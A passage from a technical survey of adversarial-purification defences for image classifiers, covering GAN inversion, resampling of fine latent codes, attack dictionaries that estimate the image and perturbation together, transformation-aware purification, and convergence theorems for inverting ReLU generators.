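| one style code per layer (W+) | 9,216 | 5.4% |
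| W+ and all noise maps (StyleGAN2) | about 2.8 million | about 94% |

These are not predictions, because the range is curved and attackers do not choose random directions, but experiments support the last row. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports that fitting all the noise maps reduced the squared reconstruction error more than a hundredfold. *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) found that a trained StyleGAN could then reproduce images from almost any dataset, but the latent code lost its meaning. A defender should therefore leave the noise maps out of the search.

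Whether to use W+ is less clear-cut. Tov and colleagues trained one encoder to use W+ freely and another to stay near W. Staying near W raised the squared error from 0.03 to 0.05 on faces and from 0.11 to 0.16 on horses, but people shown pairs of reconstructions judged the one from that encoder more realistic in 56% of comparisons for faces and 94% for horses. The choice is a matter of taste when editing photographs, but in a defence, part of the freer encoder's accuracy comes from reproducing the perturbation.

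Poirier-Ginter and Lalonde (2023) studied a related problem, repairing damaged photographs, in *Robust Unsupervised StyleGAN Image Restoration*. They found that moving to W+ or using a stronger optimiser brings the result closer to the damaged image but makes it less realistic. As a compromise, they widen the search gradually, with 150 steps in W, 150 in W+, and 150 with a separate code for every convolution filter, reducing the step size at each stage. The same settings worked for light and heavy noise, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget. However, the method uses an approximate model of the damage, which a defender is not given for an attack.

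### Keeping the coarse codes and resampling the fine ones

Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, make use of the layers' division of labour. The label usually depends on broad features, they argue, and a small perturbation mostly affects fine detail. So the defence keeps the coarse codes from the input and replaces much of the rest with random ones. With N latent codes, numbered from coarse (0) to fine (N − 1), it works as follows:

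1. Optionally blur x' or add Gaussian noise to it.
2. Pass the result through an encoder to get codes z₀ᵉ, …, z_{N−1}ᵉ.
3. Draw a fresh random code zᵢˢ for each level.
4. Mix the two: zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)zᵢᵉ + αᵢzᵢˢ.
5. Generate an image from the mixed codes and classify it.

The method deliberately moves the result away from the closest image, so the result is not a projection. It needs no gradient search and works with existing generators and encoders. The builder only has to choose the weights αᵢ. The simplest rule, αᵢ = (i + 1)/N, keeps 94% of the coarsest of 18 codes and nothing of the finest. A cosine rule follows the same pattern but keeps more of the first few codes. Serez and colleagues also learned the weights by Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a few settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. They scored each choice of weights by its accuracy on FGSM images.

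They ran three experiments:

| Task | Generator and encoder | Image size | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| male or female, CelebA-HQ faces | StyleGAN2, Tov and colleagues' encoder | 256 × 256 | 18 |
| 100 identities, CelebA faces | NVAE, a variational autoencoder | 64 × 64 | 24 |
| four body types, Stanford Cars | StyleGAN2, Style Transformer encoder | 128 × 128 | 16 |

Serez and colleagues used StyleGAN2 only for the easy tasks because its encoders reconstruct images imperfectly. For the only task with many classes, they used NVAE, which is not a GAN. Their evidence for GAN inversion therefore covers only tasks with two and four classes, and it would be rash to extend it to tasks such as telling bird species apart, where the label depends on small markings.

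The evidence that coarse codes carry the label is also mixed. One experiment used 512 random sets of weights on each task to measure how strongly accuracy correlated with a steady increase in the weights from coarse to fine. The correlation was 0.61 for identities but only 0.27 for the male/female task and 0.21 for cars. The learned weights for the male/female task mainly preserved codes 2, 5 and 6, and resampled the others. They defended against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, but not against CW.

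The attacks went through the defence. The attacker had full access to the encoder, generator and classifier, and used DeepFool, CW and AutoAttack (a standard suite of attacks) to look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the classifier. Because the defence draws random codes, the attacker averaged gradients over up to 32 runs (expectation over transformation). The test is easier to run than those of Cowboy or InvGAN because there is no search loop to differentiate through. It is also a much better test, although it covered only 100 images per task.

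Serez and colleagues plot attack success against perturbation size but give no table of clean or robust accuracy. On the male/female task, adversarial training did best under DeepFool and CW but failed under AutoAttack, while the purification methods performed about equally. For identities and cars, the best method was generally ND-VAE, an autoencoder trained specifically to remove perturbations, and Serez and colleagues' method was competitive. Their defence therefore needs almost no training to perform about as well as purpose-built autoencoders, but the results don't suggest that it is stronger.

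Its main weakness is probably the encoder. The argument depends on small pixel changes not moving the coarse codes far, but an encoder is itself a neural network, and small changes to its input might move its output a lot. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes UnGANable, a tool that protects portraits from deepfakes by adding an imperceptible perturbation that makes GAN inversion return inaccurate codes. Someone attacking a classifier that relies on inversion would want much the same effect.

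### Comparing the options

Much recent work still searches a latent space or encodes the image, but replaces the GAN with another model. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) argues that optimising GAN codes often gives unclear images and a weak defence, and instead searches the latent space of a different generative model. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (2025) uses an autoencoder. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) adjusts the latent code of a diffusion model until its reconstruction error falls below a threshold. One defence inverts a large GAN, StyleGAN-XL, on CIFAR-10 and estimates the perturbation along with the image.

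For small images, starting from an encoder's estimate and then searching briefly looks like the best use of computing time. For larger photographs with a few broad classes, resampling the fine codes is the only option below that has been tested against several strong adaptive attacks. Lin and colleagues measured the clean accuracies given for Defense-GAN and InvGAN.

| Option | Work per image | Clean accuracy | Most complex images tested | Strongest attack tested |
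|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | typically 10 starts × 200 steps | MNIST 98%, Fashion-MNIST 81%, CIFAR-10 44%, CelebA 89% | small colour photographs | adaptive (BPDA) on greyscale images; RP on colour |
| InvGAN | encoder pass, then 1,000 steps | MNIST 99%, Fashion-MNIST 88%, CIFAR-10 66%, CelebA 93% | small colour photographs | adaptive (BPDA) on greyscale images; RP on colour |
| InvGAN's encoder alone | one pass | CIFAR-10 59%, with a simpler generator | small colour photographs | none |
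| Cowboy | 1 start × 5,000 steps | not reported after cleaning | small colour photographs | classifier-only |
| StyleGAN2, gradual widening from W | 450 steps | not tested with a classifier | 1,024 × 1,024 faces | none; ordinary image damage only |
| StyleGAN2, resampled fine codes | one pass | no figures, only attack-success curves | 256 × 256 faces, two classes | adaptive DeepFool, CW and AutoAttack |

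## Estimating the image and the perturbation together

Plain inversion treats the perturbation as whatever remains when the search ends. The alternative is to give it a term of its own and fit

x' ≈ G(z) + D·c,

where D is now a matrix, not the discriminator. Its columns are examples of adversarial perturbations, and the coefficients c determine how much of each to use.

A toy example shows how estimating the perturbation along with the image can help. Suppose images are points in a plane, the generator can produce only points on the horizontal axis, and the clean image is (3, 0). The attacker adds a perturbation of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so x' = (3.6, 0.8). Projection moves x' to (3.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.6, the part of the perturbation that lies along the axis. A defender who knows the direction of the attack can instead solve z + 0.6c = 3.6 and 0.8c = 0.8, where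 z is the clean image's position on the axis and c is the length of the perturbation. This gives c = 1 and z = 3, which recovers the clean image exactly.

Estimating both together helps only because we know something about the perturbation. If D could produce any perturbation, every z would fit perfectly, because D·c could make up the difference. If the attack pointed along the axis, fitting could not separate it from the image.

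The extra term can also help identify the type of attack. If each column of D comes from a known type, the columns that the fit relies on are evidence of which type the attacker used.

### Attack dictionaries

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, developed the idea without a generator. They assumed that clean images lie in a union of linear subspaces, one for each class, so that a new image is a weighted sum of training images from its class. This assumption fits images of one person's face under changing light well but handwritten digits poorly, although they argue that sums of a few training images can still approximate a curved set piece by piece.

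Their model uses two matrices, which they call dictionaries. The image dictionary contains training images, with one block of columns per class. The attack dictionary D contains perturbations computed on training images with PGD under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with one block for each combination of class and norm. With 200 training images per block, the MNIST dictionaries have 2,000 image columns and 6,000 attack columns.

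It isn't obvious that old perturbations should describe a new one. The argument relies on the ReLU network, a common design in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region it computes a linear function plus a constant,

f(x) = Pᵀx + q.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is then always a combination of the columns of P, which has only one column per class (ten for MNIST). So if a test image shares a region with some training images, its gradient should be a combination of theirs. Thaker and colleagues also assume that the training images in a region all belong to one class, which is why a single block should be enough.

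This argument suits a single ℓ2 gradient step best. An ℓ∞ attack takes the sign of every entry, which is a nonlinear operation, and their PGD attacks took 100 or 200 steps, which may cross from one region to another. Experiments are needed to test whether the dictionary describes these attacks well enough.

With 8,000 columns and only 784 pixels, there are infinitely many ways to write x' as a sum of columns, and most of them are meaningless. The method therefore penalises the use of many blocks. It minimises

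½‖x' − D_s c_s − D c‖₂² + λ_s Σ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + λ_a Σ ‖c[i][j]‖₂,

where D_s is the image dictionary, i runs over the classes and j over the types of attack, and the weights λ_s and λ_a set the strength of the penalty. Because the lengths are not squared, it is cheaper to stay within one block. Using two columns with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 costs √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 if they belong to the same block and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 if they belong to different ones. With squared lengths, both would cost 1.

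To save computation, the solver starts with all coefficients at zero and adds blocks one at a time, choosing those that best match the part of x' not yet explained. The predicted class is the one whose image block, added to the attack term, comes closest to x'. The attack type is likewise the one whose block, added to the image term, leaves the smallest error. The defender can use the predicted class directly or give the cleaned image to the original network.

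Thaker and colleagues also prove a condition under which both answers are right. Take every image that the correct image block and the correct attack block can jointly produce. Recovery is certain if

largest angle to the correct columns < smallest angle to any wrong column,

with the angles measured by a formula that treats each block as a unit. In other words, the correct columns must cover their own subspace densely, and the wrong ones must stay well away from it. The theorem assumes that x' is exactly a sum of columns, while the experiments use the relaxed version above, which tolerates some error.

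### Testing the linear model

The experiments used MNIST and Extended YaleB, a collection of faces of 38 people under varied lighting. The third column below gives results with the image dictionary alone, to show how much the attack term contributes. Each attack's budget is measured in that attack's norm.

| Dataset and PGD attack | Undefended network | Image dictionary only | Both dictionaries | Attack type correct |
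|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaleB, ℓ∞, 0.02 | 15% | 79% | 97% | 52% |
| YaleB, ℓ2, 0.75 | 4% | 51% | 96% | 76% |
| YaleB, ℓ1, 15 | 54% | 81% | 96% | 39% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 54% | 77% | 73% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 2.0 | 44% | 76% | 85% | 46% |
| MNIST, ℓ1, 10 | 42% | 75% | 86% | 37% |

Including the attack term raises accuracy by 26 points on average for faces and about 14 for digits. The effect is larger when the original network classifies the cleaned image. On cleaned faces, it got 2% right with the image dictionary alone and 91% with the attack term added.

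The benefit is smaller for attacks outside the dictionary. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, accuracy was 87% with both dictionaries and 89% with the image dictionary alone. Against a momentum variant of the ℓ∞ attack, which resembles PGD more closely, the attack dictionary still added 15 points.

Thaker and colleagues compare their MNIST average of 83% with 68% for the best network adversarially trained on all three norms at once. This comparison favours their method because, as described, the PGD attacks used to test it were computed on the undefended network without accounting for the dictionaries, whereas the attacks on the trained networks were computed directly on those networks. The figures for the trained networks come from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), where most of the attacks had ten random restarts.

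Testing with PGD alone also overstated the robustness of some competitors. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 69% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports 14% for it under a broader set of ℓ2 attacks, including some that do not use gradients. There is no evidence that the dictionary method would keep its accuracy under these broader attacks.

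The 83% average over norms also overstates robustness to an attacker who chooses the most effective norm for each image. Accuracy against that attacker is at most 77%, the accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. An attacker may also combine attack types, but the recovery theorem assumes a single type per image. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for locally linear models, resisting several ℓp attacks separately implies resisting blends of them, but that blends of ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts can be strictly stronger than either alone.

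### Replacing the image dictionary with a generator

Most image collections are not unions of linear subspaces, so in 2023 Thaker and colleagues replaced the image dictionary with a GAN and kept the attack dictionary. The loss becomes

‖x' − G(z) − D c‖₂² + λ Σ ‖c[i][j]‖₂,

and the method works as follows:

1. Run ordinary GAN inversion on x' to get a starting code z.
2. Hold c fixed and take a gradient step on z.
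3. Hold z fixed and take a proximal step on c, as explained below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then classify G(z).
5. Report the type of attack whose block best fits the remainder, x' − G(z).

The proximal step is needed because the penalty has a kink at zero, where it has no gradient. The step first moves c down the gradient of the squared error alone, which gives a new vector u. It then shortens every block of u:

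c[i][j] = max(0, 1 − ηλ / ‖u[i][j]‖₂) · u[i][j].

A block shorter than ηλ becomes exactly zero, and a longer one loses ηλ of its length. This lets the method set irrelevant types of attack to zero instead of leaving small amounts of each. Thaker and colleagues also proved that the iteration converges linearly under conditions described later, with the other guarantees for trained generators.

Starting from ordinary inversion matters because the loss is still non-convex in z. If the first search ends on the wrong digit, the second stage has to correct it, which may be harder because the attack term can now account for some of the mismatch.

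The 2023 experiments gave these averages over the attacks tested:

| Dataset | Images labelled correctly | Attack type correct |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84% | 84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (100 test images) | 78% | 56% |

On MNIST, classification accuracy is only about one percentage point higher with the generator than with the two dictionaries used in 2022. The generator mainly improves attack identification, where the 2022 method averaged 52%. This may be because a generator models clean digits more accurately, leaving less of the digit in the remainder used to identify the attack.

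The CIFAR-10 result is more interesting, since Defense-GAN and InvGAN reached only 44% and 66% there even on clean images. But Thaker and colleagues used StyleGAN-XL, a far stronger generator, so the improvement may not come from modelling the perturbation. They also tested only 100 images, which gives the 78% figure a standard error of about four points.

With this method, accuracy on unattacked MNIST digits fell to 94%, while the undefended network in the 2022 experiments reached 99%. The fit may include an attack term even when the image is clean, if a few attack columns match part of a stroke better than the generator does. That would be a reason to raise λ, although a higher λ would also remove less of a real perturbation.

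Under ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, the method reached 75% accuracy, well below the 90% of a network adversarially trained for that norm. The size of the perturbation may explain some of the gap, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 8.4, while the ℓ2 attack in the 2022 tests had a budget of 2.0. A defender who expects only ℓ∞ attacks would do better with adversarial training. The argument for the joint method is that it handles several norms fairly well without retraining the classifier.

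As described, the 2023 attacks were also computed on the classifier alone, so none of these figures measures robustness to an adaptive attacker. This is a particular concern for an attack dictionary because its columns are perturbations that fool the bare classifier, and an attacker who targets the whole pipeline would look for different ones.

### Identifying the attack

Identifying the attack does not directly affect the label, but it can help an investigator trace the tools used in an incident. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) calls the general problem reverse engineering of deceptions. It estimates the perturbation with a trained denoiser and uses the estimate to infer which parts of the image the attacker targeted.

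Most work on the problem trains a network to recognise attacks instead of solving for them. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) uses one network to identify both the attack and its settings. When tested on four versions of PGD that differed in step size and number of steps, the network identified the right version for at least 95% of images. It did worse on the weakest FGSM attack (76%) and recognised only 86% of clean images as clean.

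Estimating the perturbation accurately seems to be the hard part. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) identified the attack almost perfectly when given the true δ, but only 84.49% of the time from estimates made with simple signal processing. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) also finds that including the perturbation helps. It trains a network to reconstruct the clean image, then subtracts the reconstruction from the input to isolate the perturbation. A better generator should therefore improve attack identification even where it does little to help recover the correct label.

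Thaker and colleagues found in 2022 that increasing the attack budget on MNIST made the type of attack easier to identify but the digit harder to recognize.

### Blur, occlusion and distortion

An attack dictionary describes changes that the attacker adds to the image. Blurring or slightly bending a photograph also changes its pixel values, but the change depends on the image. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn black pixels white all along the edge, so the perturbation can have a very large ℓ2 norm even though a person barely notices it.

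Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, therefore model the process that produced the attacked image. They write x' = T(x, κ), where T is a known kind of transformation and κ contains its unknown settings:

- For blur, κ is the small grid of weights used to average neighbouring pixels.
- For occlusion, κ is the pattern, position and size of a patch.
- For distortion, κ records how far each pixel has moved.

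The method estimates x and κ together by minimising

‖denoise(x + noise) − x‖₂² + λ₁ φ(κ) + λ₂ ‖x' − T(x, κ)‖₂².

The first term uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images. If x looks like a natural image, the model can remove noise added to it and return something close to x, so the term is small. The function φ is smallest when the transformation leaves the image unchanged, which discourages implausible transformations. The last term requires the estimated image and transformation to reproduce the input. Starting with x = x' and a transformation that does nothing, the method alternates gradient steps on x and κ, usually 500 times.

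Replacing x with G(z) and dropping the first term would turn this into GAN inversion with a transformation in between. Nan and colleagues tested only diffusion models.

If T adds κ to the image and κ can take any value without penalty, the last term of the formula can always reach zero, so only the first term matters. The method then reduces to LM, an existing purification method that changes the input until it looks more natural.

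They compared the two, along with adversarial training and DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. "Additive" is an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, with a budget of 24/255 on GTSRB and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each number is the accuracy on 512 attacked images.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DiffPure | LM | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, type unknown |
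|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, blur | 57% | 62% | 62% | 53% | 87% | 76% |
| GTSRB, occlusion | 14% | 20% | 46% | 14% | 74% | 57% |
| GTSRB, distortion | 2% | 20% | 22% | 9% | 51% | 37% |
| GTSRB, additive | 3% | 48% | 61% | 79% | 83% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 10% | 20% | 59% | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, occlusion | 11% | 76% | 70% | 36% | 77% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, distortion | 0% | 14% | 23% | 13% | 48% | 25% |
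| CIFAR-10, additive | 0% | 35% | 79% | 70% | 83% | 77% |

Modelling the right transformation helps greatly on traffic signs. LM doesn't improve accuracy against occlusion there, while NAPPure raises it from 14% to 74%. But the defender has to know which type of attack to expect. The version for unknown types combines all four transformations and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that the search can reduce. It is still well ahead of the alternatives on GTSRB except under additive attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it averages 60% accuracy, compared with 58% for DiffPure. On 512 images from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, even knowing the type brought only modest gains, with 21.5% accuracy under blur compared with 20.8% for DiffPure.

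Nan and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box for each defence, but the objective they give maximises the classifier's loss on the transformed image and contains no purification step. Going by that objective, the attacks target only the classifier, and the figures would probably be lower against an adaptive attacker.

The method also needs careful tuning. They chose λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each type of attack by testing combinations on attacked validation images. For distortion on GTSRB, raising λ₁ from 0.01 to 1 with λ₂ at 5 cut accuracy from 57% to 6%, because the search could no longer undo the distortion. Against occlusion, accuracy rose from 63% at 100 search steps to 74% at 500, then fell to 61% at 1,000. They suspect that a long search over-optimises the transformation's settings. As with Defense-GAN, a builder still has to decide when to stop the search, even when the perturbation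 has its own term.

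## Convergence guarantees for generators with random weights

Defense-GAN needs restarts because its loss is non-convex in z, so gradient descent can stop at the wrong z. Several theorems rule this out for certain generators, but nearly all of them assume random weights. They are still useful to someone building a defense, because they show which properties make a generator easy to invert.

### A search that gets stuck

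The problem already appears in a generator with one layer, two latent numbers and four pixels:

G(z) = (max(z₁, 0), max(−z₁, 0), max(z₂, 0), max(−z₂, 0)).

In this example, the generator is a ReLU layer whose weight matrix A has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true code is z* = (1, 1) and there is no perturbation, so the image is x = (1, 0, 1, 0). The loss is the sum of one term for each latent coordinate. The term for z₁ is (z₁ − 1)² when z₁ is positive and 1 + z₁² when it is negative, and the term for z₂ has the same form.

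If the search starts at a negative z₁, the gradient is 2z₁, and each step multiplies z₁ by 1 − 2η. With a step size η below ½, z₁ creeps up towards zero and never crosses it, even though the loss keeps falling on the other side. The outcome therefore depends entirely on the signs of the starting code:

| Signs of the starting code | Where the search ends | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ positive, z₂ positive | (1, 1), the true code | 0 |
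| z₁ negative, z₂ positive | (0, 1) | 1 |
| z₁ positive, z₂ negative | (1, 0) | 1 |
| both negative | (0, 0) | 2 |

Starting points in three quarters of the plane lead to a wrong code. Ten random starts would all fail about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), which a defender might tolerate. But with 20 latent numbers and 40 pixels in the same design, only one start in 2²⁰, or about a million, would succeed.

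Yet subtraction inverts this generator, since z₁ is the first pixel minus the second. Gradient descent fails even though the image contains all the information needed.

### Hardness in the worst case

There is probably no fast method that inverts every ReLU generator. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) proved that deciding whether a four-layer ReLU network can produce a given output is NP-complete. A fast method for this would lead to fast methods for every other problem in NP, including many for which none is known.

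The proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle. Each variable is 1 for true or −1 for false, and a clause such as "a or b or not c" becomes a unit that computes

ReLU(−a − b + c − 2).

If all three parts of the clause fail, −a − b + c equals 3 and the unit outputs 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1 and the unit outputs 0. The last layer adds these outputs, so a total of zero means the code satisfies every clause. To stop the search from using values between true and false, the first two layers clip every latent number to between −1 and 1, and a second output adds the absolute values of the clipped numbers. Requiring this second output to equal the number of variables forces each clipped number to be 1 or −1.

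The theorem means that a guarantee needs some assumption about the weights. It does not show that any useful generator is hard to invert, because its network turns many numbers into two, while an image generator turns a few numbers into many.

Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, derived lower bounds on running time that grow exponentially with the latent dimension. These bounds depend on the exponential time hypothesis or its strong version, both of which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. Their reductions are still valid. The reduction for the ℓ2 norm starts from NP-complete problems, so it is still NP-hard to decide whether any generated image lies within a given ℓ2 distance of the input, which is close to what a defender needs to know. The refutation also does not speed up inversion in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed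 refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Solving one layer at a time

Lei and colleagues also found a way to do without gradients. Suppose x = ReLU(Az) for a single layer, and write aᵢ for the rows of A. Each positive pixel then gives an equation and each black pixel an inequality:

aᵢ · z = xᵢ where xᵢ > 0,

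aᵢ · z ≤ 0 where xᵢ = 0.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the four-pixel example, the two positive pixels give z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 immediately.

With several layers, the method starts at the image and works backwards, solving for each layer's input and using it as the output of the layer before. This requires each solution to be unique. If the weights are Gaussian, about half of a layer's outputs are positive, so a layer at least 2.1 times as wide as its input very probably gives enough equations to determine that input. Without uniqueness, it is unclear which solution to pass back, and the set of valid codes can be nonconvex. In one two-layer example by Lei and colleagues, the codes (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both produce the target but their midpoint does not.

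For noisy images, the method replaces the equations with ranges as wide as the noise. The largest error in z is then at most

(2/c)ᵈ × (the largest error in any pixel),

where d is the number of layers and c is a constant that depends on the weights. The bound grows exponentially with depth, and it applies only if enough units in each layer are clearly brighter than the noise.

In experiments on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, gradient descent found every code when the latent dimension was small but none when it was 60 or more. The layer-by-layer method found every code up to dimension 109. On a small GAN trained on MNIST, with layers of 20, 60 and 784 units, gradient descent missed the global minimum almost every time, while the linear programs usually came close to the true code. But this generator is smaller than a defender would normally want. Lei and colleagues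 had to limit its hidden layer to 60 units because a generated digit usually has only about 70 to 100 non-zero pixels, and the other pixels give no equations.

### The weight distribution condition

Gradient descent also works if the rows of each weight matrix A point in enough different directions. Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, formalized this as the weight distribution condition. It requires that, for any two codes u and v, the rows aᵢ of A that are active for both (aᵢ · u and aᵢ · v are both positive) are spread out much as random rows would be.

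In symbols, A satisfies the condition with constant ω if, for all nonzero u and v,

‖ Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ − Q(u, v) ‖ ≤ ω,

where the sum runs over the rows active for both codes, and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The matrix Q is the average that Gaussian rows would give:

Q(u, v) = (π − θ)/(2π) · I + (sin θ)/(2π) · M.

Here θ is the angle between u and v, I is the identity matrix, and M swaps the directions of u and v and sends any vector perpendicular to both to zero. When u = v, Q is ½I. Half the rows are active, and their combined effect is the same in every direction.

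The four-pixel generator fails this test badly. For the nearly identical codes u = (1, 0.01) and v = (1, −0.01), only the row pointing along z₁ is active for both. With the weights divided by √2 to match the scale of the definition, the sum is therefore ½ in that direction and 0 in the other, while Q is almost ½ in both. So ω is about ½, and the theorems require it to be tiny. A small change in z₂ removes all the information about z₂, which is how the search gets stuck.

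A wide Gaussian layer avoids this because so many rows are active for both codes that no single row matters much. The sum has one independent term per active row and settles near its average as the layer widens. It is harder to guarantee this for every pair of codes at once, but Hand and Voroninski show that it holds, with high probability, if a layer with k inputs has at least Ck log k outputs, where C grows as ω shrinks. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) later removed the logarithm, so each layer only has to be wider than the last by a constant factor.

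### What the loss looks like

Hand and Voroninski assume that the network has at least two layers and no biases (constants added inside a layer), that every layer satisfies the condition with a small enough ω, and that the image is exactly G(z*). They prove that moving against the gradient then lowers the loss at every nonzero code outside two small neighbourhoods, one around the true code z* and the other around −s·z*, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the depth. At zero, the loss falls in every direction, so zero is a local maximum.

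The point −s·z* arises because ReLU layers reduce the angle between opposite codes. The codes z* and −z* are 180° apart, but they activate opposite halves of the first layer, so its outputs for them are at right angles. Each further layer reduces the angle again. Without biases, doubling a code also doubles its image, so the loss along the ray from zero through −z* is a parabola. Its lowest point is at −s·z*, where s is the cosine of the final angle. The gradient there also has no component perpendicular to the ray, because the distribution of the random weights is the same in all directions perpendicular to z*.

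For very wide layers, the numbers are:

| Layers | Angle between the images of z* and −z* | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 |
| 2 | 71° | 0.32 |
| 3 | 60° | 0.49 |
| 4 | 53° | 0.60 |

With one layer, the second point coincides with zero, as in the four-pixel search that started from two negative numbers and ended at (0, 0). The theorem therefore requires at least two layers.

### Checking −z

The theorem describes the loss but gives no algorithm, and a plain search could still end up near −s·z*. Huang, Hand and colleagues (2018), in *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors*, added one check to prevent this:

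1. Start from any nonzero code z.
2. Compute the loss at z and at −z, and keep whichever code has the lower loss.
3. Take a gradient step, and return to step 2.

The check requires one more forward pass per step. It works because the mirror image of the bad point, −s·z*, is s·z*, which lies on the correct side. In a wide four-layer network, the loss is about 0.63‖x‖² at −s·z* but only 0.16‖x‖² at s·z*, so the search moves to s·z*.

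Even with the check, the search can fail if the weights are not well spread. In the four-pixel example, the check corrects a start with two negative numbers but not one with mixed signs. For instance, the loss is 1.01 at (−0.1, 1) and 2.81 at (0.1, −1), so a search that starts at the first point does not switch to the second and ends at (0, 1).

Huang and colleagues also allow for noise. Write e = x' − G(z*) for everything in the input that the true code does not explain, which includes both the perturbation and any representation error. If ω and e are small enough, then after some finite number of steps N,

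‖G(z_t) − G(z*)‖₂ ≤ 1.2 · 2^(−d/2) · C^(t−N) · ‖z_N − z*‖₂ + K‖e‖₂,

where C is a number below 1 and K is a constant. The first term shrinks by a fixed factor at every step (linear convergence), leaving an error proportional to the noise. Without noise, the search recovers the image exactly.

The second term gives a defender only a weak guarantee. The input x' was already within ‖e‖₂ of G(z*), so the bound shows that the projection has removed some of the perturbation only if K is below 1. K can't be far below 1, because the theorem covers every small e, including perturbations along the generator's range that no projection can remove.

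The conditions are also extremely strict. The theorem requires ω to be at most a constant divided by d⁹⁰, where d is the number of layers (Huang and colleagues call the latent dimension k). With only two layers, d⁹⁰ is about 10²⁷. The required width grows with 1/ω², so if the unspecified constants were all 1, each layer would have to be more than 10⁵⁴ times as wide as its input. The noise limit has d⁴² in its denominator, so with two layers the noise e must be less than a trillionth of the size of the image.

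No real network comes near these figures, and Huang and colleagues do not suggest that they are necessary. In their experiments, the method recovered low-dimensional latent codes from two-layer random networks with 250 and 600 units, and a typical run began to converge linearly after about 20 steps. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the search succeeds on such networks rather than as a list of requirements they must meet.

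### PLUGIn

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *PLUGIn*, changed the search direction itself, and so needed less from the layer widths. An ordinary gradient ignores every unit that is inactive at the current code. PLUGIn keeps them all:

z ← z − η A₁ᵀA₂ᵀ⋯A_dᵀ (G(z) − x').

The product of the weight matrices never changes, so the defender can compute it once.

Leaving out the ReLUs on the way back may look like a mistake, but with Gaussian weights it gives the right direction on average. For a single layer with weights of variance 1/n, where n is the number of outputs, the average of AᵀReLU(Az) is exactly ½z. With η = 2, the first step from a fixed z therefore lands, on average, at

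z − 2(½z − ½z*) = z*,

wherever it started. In the four-pixel example, the result is exact and not just an average. There AᵀG(z) = z, so a single PLUGIn step with η = 1 reaches (1, 1) from any start, including the three quarters of the plane where gradient descent fails. The inactive rows contain the missing information, and the ordinary gradient discards it.

Later steps are harder to analyse because z then depends on the weights. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with a step size of 2ᵈ and with high probability, the distance to z* still halves at every step until it reaches a limit set by the noise. Their result requires layer i to have at least about 5ⁱ times as many units as the latent code, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The required width depends on the size of the latent code, not the previous layer, so a later layer can be narrower than an earlier one. *Signal Recovery with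 Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) also relaxes the requirement that every layer expand.

The condition is weaker but still hard to meet. With 20 latent numbers and three layers, it asks for about 100, 500 and 2,500 units even if the constant and logarithms are ignored, and an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. The noise term in the bound on the image error is

90 · 2ᵈ · √(k/n) · ‖e‖₂,

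where n is now the number of pixels. For three layers, 20 latent numbers and 784 pixels, this is 115‖e‖₂. To bring the factor below 1, the image would need more than ten million pixels.

The bound also requires noise that does not depend on the generator's weights, so it does not cover an attacker who uses the weights to design δ. Joshi and colleagues removed random noise from MNIST digits with a trained generator that violates their width condition, so the method can work outside the theorem. But on synthetic data, the method's errors appeared to be larger than gradient descent's by a constant factor. Someone building a defense might try the method when gradient descent keeps getting stuck, then finish with ordinary gradient steps.

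### Guarantees since 2024

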